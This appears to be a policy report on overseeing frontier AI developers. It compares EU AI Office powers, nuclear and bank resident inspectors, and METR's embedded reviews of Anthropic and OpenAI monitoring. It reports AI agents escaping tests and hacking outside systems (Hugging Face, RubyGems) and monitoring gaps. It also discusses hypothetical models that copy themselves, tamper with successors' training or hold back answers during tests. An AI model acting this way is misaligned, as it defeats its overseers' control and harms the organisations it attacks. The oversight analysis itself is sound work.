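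Providers have extra duties if their model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes this as a risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. The 2024 act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can add other models based on their test results, number of users and access to tools. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

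### The Commission's powers

Four articles of the act set out what the Commission can do to a provider.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance | Several rounds of requests since August |
| 92 | Test a model itself or appoint experts to do so | None |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
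| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

A request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act must give a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. Testing usually comes later. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can then request the source code or access to the model through the interface that other software uses.

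The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets detailed rules for these tests. The Commission can also ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off any logs of what the testers do, which stops the company from learning the test questions. On paper, this is deeper access than AISI usually gets by agreement.

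Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request measures from a provider and fine one that ignores the request. It can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but the article oddly does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. For these models, the Commission may request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that a provider restrict or recall a model whenever this is "necessary and appropriate", and it can still fine a provider for breaking Article 55. But an office without the staff to run an evaluation may have few options between asking questions and taking the harshest measures.

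The implementing rules also let the Commission order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if a provider appears to have broken the act and there is a risk of serious damage. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to block a release. But none of the four articles mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission had no right to create them in its own rules.

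Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking any other rule. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it expected a 25% chance of the maximum fine, its expected cost would be €150 million, which might be less than it would lose by delaying an important product for a few weeks. The threat of losing the EU market is therefore probably a stronger reason to cooperate than the fine. Fines are also slow, since a provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the penalty.

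### What the Commission has done so far

Providers have had duties under the act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus did not change that date. It did postpone the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

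The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. The requests asked how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) links to an Agence Europe report that more than 30 providers received requests.

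A second round of requests followed the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily given the office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

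The legal right made some difference here, because the AI Office could insist on better documents and threaten a fine. But three months after its first requests, the Commission was still asking questions, and outsiders cannot tell how good the answers were.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers the "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers when the discussions are not enough. If a provider offers to add safeguards during these discussions, the Commission can make the promise legally binding. This approach could produce results faster than a court case, but a provider might also prolong the discussions to delay an evaluation.

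The Commission's spokesman said on September 11 that the act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). At that point the Commission had only requested information. It has started cautiously before. When its rules for very large online platforms took effect in 2023, it opened several cases within months but issued no fines in those cases in the first year (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

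### Staff, money and outside experts

The unit that uses these powers had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three days later the Commission announced 38 additional people for the AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), so most of the 38 either work elsewhere in the office or were part of the earlier count.

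Forty people is little more than one per provider that received a request in August. Most of these providers probably do not make models with systemic risk, so the unit can concentrate on a few companies. But it also needs lawyers and policy staff, which leaves fewer people to test models. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and doesn't have to prepare cases that will stand up in court.

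The office needs the same scarce experts as AISI and the frontier developers. The Commission pays staff on scales that apply across the EU institutions, which gives it little room to compete with a developer's offer. Permanent officials usually have to pass a formal competition that can take many months, but the Commission can hire more quickly on temporary contracts. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

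The New York Times found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the act. According to Christoph, the advocacy group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, but its target is not excessive compared with AISI's current size.

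Outside experts could fill some of the gap. The Commission can keep a standing list of evaluators and appoint them without a new selection each time. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A stricter rule would be hard to apply because, as Christoph notes, very few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models.

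The act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, including one the office has missed or would rather ignore, which gives the office a reason to evaluate the model. The panel cannot compel a provider to give it information. It can ask the Commission to request the information, but the AI Office assesses whether to send the request, according to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators.

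A small staff lowers *E*, the probability that an overseer is informed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office has the people to reach the right answer in only 40% of cases, that the law gives it access to what it needs 90% of the time, and that 90% of its findings reach the Commission undistorted. Then *E* = 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. A staff with twice the skill but access only 50% of the time would do slightly better, at 0.36. If the office doubled its own skill and kept the same access, *E* would rise to 0.648.

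### The Code of Practice

Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice arrange some of the outside testing themselves, which reduces the office's workload. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025 as a way to comply with the act. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026).

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. The code allows two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators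 are scarce. Signatories also choose the evaluators, who may want to be hired again.

Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties and must find another way to show that they meet them. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, these companies should expect more requests for information and provide more detail. The office can demand documents from Meta, which did not sign, and test its models, just as it can with a signatory such as OpenAI.

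Even with full access, the office may be checking providers against standards they set themselves. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public list of such choices, which providers would have to report but could make as they saw fit. This would help the office compare providers, but the office would still need its own experts to judge whether a choice was reasonable.

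### Foreign providers and unreleased models

Most frontier developers are American, so the office's leverage over them depends on the value of the EU market. A company that sells widely in Europe has a strong reason to comply with the office's requests, and the EU has more leverage than Britain because its market is much larger. But a company can keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did in September when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations. Ordering such a model off the EU market would achieve nothing, because it isn't sold there. The US government might also object to a large fine, or order a company not to hand over a model.

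The harder legal question is whether the act covers a model before its release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the summer's incidents raised this doubt because they happened during testing. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a company that lets an agent escape during a test may have broken the law even if it has not released the model.

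Critics point out that the act generally exempts research and testing done before a model is on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks a real company has acted in the real world. But a developer could argue that it was running a closed test that went wrong.

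The Commission has the better argument about the act's purpose, because a duty to assess a model's risks would be of little use if it began only after release. But the critics may be closer to the act's wording, and no court has ruled on the question. The answer matters most for models that companies use only in-house, because once a model goes on sale in the EU, the office can demand records of how the company developed and tested it.

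The office also may not know what to ask about. In May 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the report that the act required. The office has launched a tool for company employees to report breaches confidentially, and the Commission can interview staff during investigations. The office could learn from a tip which records to request, which a small staff would have trouble working out for itself.

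### Independence from the Commission

The AI Office is not a separate legal entity. The AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission, so its staff work for the institution that decides what to do with their findings. This lets the Commission act on a finding without waiting for another body to pass it on. The American president also can't dismiss the staff.

But the Commission also wants European companies to build and use more AI, and it must consider how the US government will respond to penalties for American firms. Under its first article, in the text published by ETO Agora, the act is meant to promote the uptake of AI and support innovation as well as protect people from harm. The New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the act's implementation. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement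 was "not on the level" he would like.

The rules on outside evaluators protect an evaluation from interference by the provider but do little to protect it from the Commission, which decides whether to test a model and who will do it. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish the results or send them to the European Parliament. Commissioners who wanted to avoid a dispute with a developer or the US government could decline to order an evaluation. The scientific panel could send an alert but could not overrule them.

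## Inspectors working inside firms: nuclear plants, banks and AI companies

An outside regulator such as the EU's AI Office often has to guess which records a company holds before it can ask for them. Resident inspectors have to guess less because they work on the company's premises, where they can watch what happens, read internal records and talk to employees. Inspectors general do something similar inside government agencies. US regulators keep resident inspectors at nuclear plants and large banks, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced comparable access for a group of outside evaluators.

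### Residents at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. LegiStorm's *Is It Working*, a GAO report from the programme's early years, describes a trial in which two resident inspectors covered four reactor sites. The trial began in 1974, and by 1978 the NRC had assigned 20 inspectors to plants. In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

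A site typically has a senior resident inspector and at least one other resident inspector, with the number depending on how many reactors the site has and how well it performs. According to the NRC (1997), the programme's aims were to know more about conditions at each plant, check the operator's performance independently, and respond better to accidents.

The residents' right of access is unusually strong. Under the federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw, a plant must give them office space (250 square feet is the suggested guide) and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have met the identification, security and radiation rules. Plant employees may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so a resident can walk into the control room on a Sunday night and see how the plant normally runs.

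Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so they may meet its employees at school events or church. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships with the plant's staff or contractors. An inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, according to the NRC (2022).

Tirole's work suggests rotation as one remedy for collusion, but rotation reduces inspectors' expertise. If a new resident needs a year to learn a plant, learning takes up half of each posting under a two-year limit and a seventh under a seven-year limit. Moving can also be hard on inspectors' families and finances. An older NRC paper discussed these hardships and whether a plant's record called for continuity or "a fresh look". Since 1998 the agency has tracked residents' experience and turnover to balance expertise against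 objectivity.

### From a finding to enforcement

A resident inspector who notices a fault can raise it at once with the plant's managers, who may fix it the same day. But resident inspectors cannot order the plant to do anything. If the fault is more than minor, the NRC estimates how much it raised the yearly risk of damage to the reactor core and gives the finding a colour.

| Colour | Added yearly risk of core damage | Usual response |
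|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant corrects the fault under normal inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An additional inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader additional inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | An extensive inspection and possibly orders |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of core damage is 2 in 100,000 when a backup generator works and 8 in 100,000 when it does not, a difference of 6 in 100,000. If the generator was broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the fault added 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 in 100,000, so the finding is yellow. The plant may dispute the estimate before the NRC settles on a white, yellow or red finding.

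The NRC can also fine a plant for breaking its rules and can suspend the plant's licence. It posts inspection findings on its website and holds public meetings about each plant's performance, according to an NRC description of the process. The operator therefore knows in advance roughly what a finding will lead to. This leaves less room for bargaining than the EU's system, in which the Commission decides case by case whether to go beyond discussions.

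### What the inspectors catch and miss

The effect of resident inspectors on plant safety is hard to measure because every operating plant has had them for more than 40 years, leaving no similar plants without them for comparison. Most inspection findings are green, the lowest level of safety significance, which might mean that plants are safe or that inspectors mainly notice small problems.

One success came at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. In 2010 NRC inspectors found that it was not ready for the worst flood it was supposed to withstand. The operator disputed the finding, but the NRC rated it yellow and the plant improved its defences. In June 2011 the Missouri River surrounded the plant, which stayed safe. NRC inspectors based elsewhere also visit plants, so a case like this cannot be credited entirely to resident inspectors.

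The worst known case of inspectors missing a problem was at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The leak had been clogging filters and coolers for years. Inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not connect them with corrosion of the lid. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the problem. The inspectors could go almost anywhere that the plant's employees could, so they did not lack access.

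NRC headquarters had also hesitated. In autumn 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the same part of the reactor and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. They then accepted the company's offer to shut it in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that they had done so largely to limit the company's financial losses. The reactor did have cracks, and the delay left it running, badly damaged, for about six more weeks.

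The NRC says it has since used recommendations from its Davis-Besse task force in its yearly review of resident inspectors. The review covers staffing at each site and the inspectors' experience and turnover.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners have broad access to internal records, and regulators can restrict a bank's business or remove its managers. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which held deposits for many technology start-ups, failed anyway in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision that April.

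SVB had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

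Examiners had found many of the weaknesses well before then.

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's management rating and began preparing a written agreement to make it fix its problems |
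| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled the risk from interest rates |
| March 2023 | The bank failed before the agreement was ready |

When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average at similar banks. This shows that examiners noticed problems and were willing to record them, but that the bank had little fear of leaving them unresolved.

The examiners still underestimated the danger. In their examinations for 2020, 2021 and 2022, they noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but they issued no finding until November 2022. They were about to lower the bank's rating for that risk when SVB failed. They also rated its management as satisfactory until August 2022, partly because the bank was profitable and growing.

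The response was slow partly because SVB roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. In February 2021 it moved to the Federal Reserve's group for large banks, where a new team had to learn about it and stricter rules took effect only gradually. The Federal Reserve was also short of supervisory staff, whose numbers fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

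The review also blamed a change in policy. Congress loosened the rules for banks of SVB's size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve then reduced its own requirements. Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. They kept gathering evidence while the bank's problems grew. Preparing the written agreement took more than seven months, although it was an informal step, milder than a public order.

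This explanation deserves some caution because Michael Barr, who led the review, had a stake in it. He was in charge of supervision when the bank failed, and most of the policy change had happened under his predecessor. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about supervisors' diminished role the most interesting and most nebulous in the review. A change in attitude is hard to prove from interviews. But the GAO, which had no such stake, also found that regulators had identified SVB's problems and failed to escalate their response in time.

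A high standard of proof can be very expensive when waiting is dangerous. Suppose that restricting a healthy bank needlessly costs *c*, that a failure costs *L*, and that a restriction would prevent the failure. If the chance that the bank is in serious trouble is *p*, the regulator should act when *pL* is greater than *(1 − p)c*, or

*p > c / (c + L)*

If a failure does nine times as much harm as a needless restriction, the regulator should act once the probability of failure passes 10%. A regulator that waits until it is 80% sure will do nothing while its examiners' estimate climbs from 30% to 70%. More examiners would make the estimate more accurate, but they would not change the probability at which their managers are willing to act.

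Secrecy made it easier to wait. US bank supervisors have a good reason to keep their ratings and findings confidential, because publishing a poor rating could start the run they want to prevent. But depositors and investors therefore did not know about the open findings, and nobody outside could ask why they were still open.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The most prominent evaluator so far is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Before its staff began working inside Anthropic, METR had reviewed several of the risk reports in which the company argues that its models are safe enough.

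METR (2026) published one such review in May, about the risk that a model might automate research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests of the model. A reader without such tests would have had to accept Anthropic's argument or reject a conclusion that was probably right.

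On October 20 METR published a review of another part of the risk assessment, covering misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers did not inspect the company's systems and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

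Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026 was indeed low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on their alignment training or the safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

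The reason for judging a model's risk low matters as much as the judgment, because capabilities grow with each new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being able to do serious covert harm, a 10% chance of trying, and a 50% chance of the safeguards failing. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%, fifty times as high. An overseer who read only that METR agreed the risk was low might approve both models on the same grounds.

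The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing a weakness in monitoring could help somebody exploit it. But outsiders reading the public report would have thought too highly of the safeguards, and without METR's review they could not have known this.

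METR also took part in a separate examination of OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that two outside researchers spent three weeks with deep access to the company and found several gaps in how it monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

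### Employee-like access

In mid-October, Anthropic started giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

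Under the new terms, Anthropic also gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It said it could require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

In its first large assessment after the announcement, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which cannot be determined by testing a finished model. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published account, a broader right than it had described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did not want confidential information to help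 other AI developers.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than an unexplained gap, because readers know how much they are relying on METR's judgement. But they cannot check that judgement, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kessler's result that collusion costs nothing extra applies only when the supervisor's report is hard information, and much of METR's report is not hard information for the public.

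In a companion piece to the assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But they disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which they thought the models had plausibly already crossed. A developer that decides alone whether it has reached its own threshold has an obvious reason to interpret unclear evidence in its own favor.

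### Who controls the inspectors

The nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and AI evaluators can all see a great deal, but they answer to different people.

| Question | NRC residents | Federal Reserve examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The NRC, mostly from fees it charges the industry | The Federal Reserve, which also charges large banks for supervision | METR, a nonprofit that raises donations |
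| Who chooses the inspectors? | The NRC | The Federal Reserve | Anthropic chose METR |
| Who may publish? | The NRC, which posts its findings | The Federal Reserve, which normally keeps them secret | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Who can act on a finding? | The NRC | The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Anthropic |

Who controls the money matters more than where it comes from. Nuclear plants pay for much of their own inspection, but a plant cannot choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Financial independence removes one kind of pressure, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to work on its premises.

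*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The NRC would discourage its resident inspectors from having such ties.

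Critics have a stronger case that METR has no authority than that it cannot be independent. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times, including when the company could have vetoed the review. A disclosure rule and a limit on the length of postings, like the NRC's, would reduce the risk of capture without excluding most qualified people.

Gyges is right about authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot delay a model, impose a fine or order a repair. Its access will remain voluntary unless Congress passes one of the proposals to require evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a damaging report. That would look bad, which gives METR some protection, but a company in a close race might accept the embarrassment.

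The NRC and the Federal Reserve have the powers that METR lacks, but the NRC was slow to use them at Davis-Besse, as the Federal Reserve was at SVB. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably remove the NRC's commissioners at will, but not the Federal Reserve's governors. President Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. A resident inspector can still write an honest finding, but commissioners who fear for their jobs may hesitate to shut a plant that the president wants to keep open.

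## What a staff overseeing frontier AI would need

No existing body combines AISI's testers, the EU's legal powers and METR's daily contact with a developer's employees. A government that wanted all three would have to decide how many people to hire, what they may see, who appoints and pays them, and what happens when they find something dangerous. The estimates below are for a US staff, because most frontier developers are American.

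### How many people

The number of testers needed depends mainly on how many models are released and how long each takes to test. Suppose six frontier developers each make five major releases a year. Twelve testers spend four weeks on each release, with four assigned to hacking, four to biological weapons and four to loss of human control. That comes to 48 person-weeks per release and 1,440 a year. If each tester works 44 weeks a year, the staff needs about 33 testers.

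Two resident inspectors at each developer bring the total to 45. Doubling that adds people to invent new tests, build software, handle legal disputes and run the office. A staff of 90 would cost $36 million a year at $400,000 each, excluding computing. All these inputs are guesses, so the table shows what happens when they change.

| Assumptions | Staff | Yearly cost before computing |
|---|---|---|
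| Basic case | 90 | $36 million |
| AI agents halve the testing time | 58 | $23 million |
| Each person costs $600,000 | 90 | $54 million |
| Six residents per developer | 138 | $55 million |
| Ten releases per developer | 156 | $62 million |
| Six residents and ten releases per developer | 204 | $82 million |

Two residents per developer is probably too few. METR has six researchers at Anthropic alone. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is about 100 person-weeks on the single risk that models will try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

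How much work AI agents would save is also uncertain. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

The testing workload would also vary during the year. With 30 releases a year and four weeks of testing for each, the staff would test an average of 2.3 models at a time, and 33 testers make up nearly three teams of twelve. But if releases came at random times, more than three models would need testing at once about 20% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic together launched five models in about three weeks of September 2026. The staff could handle such peaks by moving researchers to testing for a few weeks, which is another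 reason to employ more people than the average workload requires.

The House bill to put CAISSI into law falls well short of the basic case. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would pay for 50 people but no computing. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would cover the 90 people and leave $64 million for computing. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

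Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap could come to limit hiring more than funding does, because a later Congress that gave the centre more money would still have to change the law to let the centre exceed the cap.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, and no floor vote appears to have followed. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Even if it becomes law, it would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to provide it each year.

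### What testers need to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only send a model requests and read its answers will miss important faults. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and to information about how the developer built and used it. Each kind of access lets auditors answer questions that the others leave open. Yet Charnock and colleagues found two years later that most outside evaluations still consisted of requests to a model before its release.

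| What testers can use | What they can find out |
|---|---|
| The finished model, through ordinary requests | How it responds to users, and the least it can do |
| Versions without safeguards, with their written reasoning | Whether it cannot do something harmful or only refuses to, and sometimes whether it suspects a test |
| The weights and the model's internal activity | Whether extra training brings out hidden abilities, and whether the written reasoning leaves something out |
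| Training records and earlier versions | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and when that behaviour first appeared |
| Logs of the model's use inside the company | What it did in real work, and whether the company's monitors noticed |
| Employees and internal documents | Which problems the company knew about, and which records to ask for |

A tester with access only to the public version of a model could underestimate what the model can do. Suppose that version gives useful answers to 5% of a set of dangerous biology questions. The model might lack the knowledge, its safeguards might be working, or it might be withholding answers because the questions look like a test. If a version without safeguards answers 60%, the safeguards account for most of the difference. If a little extra training, which requires access to the weights, raises the figure to 85%, the model could probably already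 do more than the earlier tests showed, and somebody who stole the weights could get the same result.

Inspectors need to see logs and talk to employees to judge whether a company supervises its models well, because the models' weights and answers cannot show this. Being on the premises does not guarantee this access. During the Hugging Face investigation, the visitors could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

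Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. The company should grant any further request unless it explains a specific reason to refuse. This rule would work well in a law because inspectors would not have to know in advance which records exist. The law would also need a quick way to enforce the rule, which the GAO lacks because it must wait at least 40 days before it can sue. One option is to start the testing period only when the staff has the access it requested, so a developer that stalls delays its own release.

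### Testing before internal use

Testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which involved models that OpenAI was still using internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. A misaligned model might set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

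Suppose an unsafe model has a 2% chance each month of causing a serious incident inside the company that developed it. If the company uses the model for five months before outsiders examine it, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. The staff therefore needs access to a model before the company gives it real work, and notice of a large training run before the run begins.

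The staff would have to work fast. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. Doing 48 person-weeks of testing in those two weeks would take 24 people. Residents could reduce that number by testing partly trained versions, though the finished model might behave differently.

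Developers also produce many more internal versions than products. If each of the six developers had 20 a year and each version received the full 48 person-weeks of testing, the staff would need 131 testers. A less demanding rule would reserve full tests for each developer's five versions with the largest gains in ability and give the other 15 a check of four person-weeks each. This would take 41 testers, eight more than in the basic case. The short checks would miss some faults, so inspectors would need the right to order a full test when they found something odd.

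### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Four US proposals from autumn 2026 differ on who would be in charge of the evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require testing and place evaluators inside frontier developers. Anthropic, his company, had already been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Under a voluntary White House accord, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

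| Proposal | Who examines the models or companies | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or organisations they license, plus evaluators inside each company | The government, through an administrative process |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the department asks |
| White House accord | Auditors that each company hires | Only the company |
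| Federal clearinghouse | Accredited auditors that the clearinghouse assigns | The four recommendations add no such power |

Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote on X that auditors under the Anthropic draft would end up competing to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This is likely if companies choose their own evaluators, as they already do under the accord.

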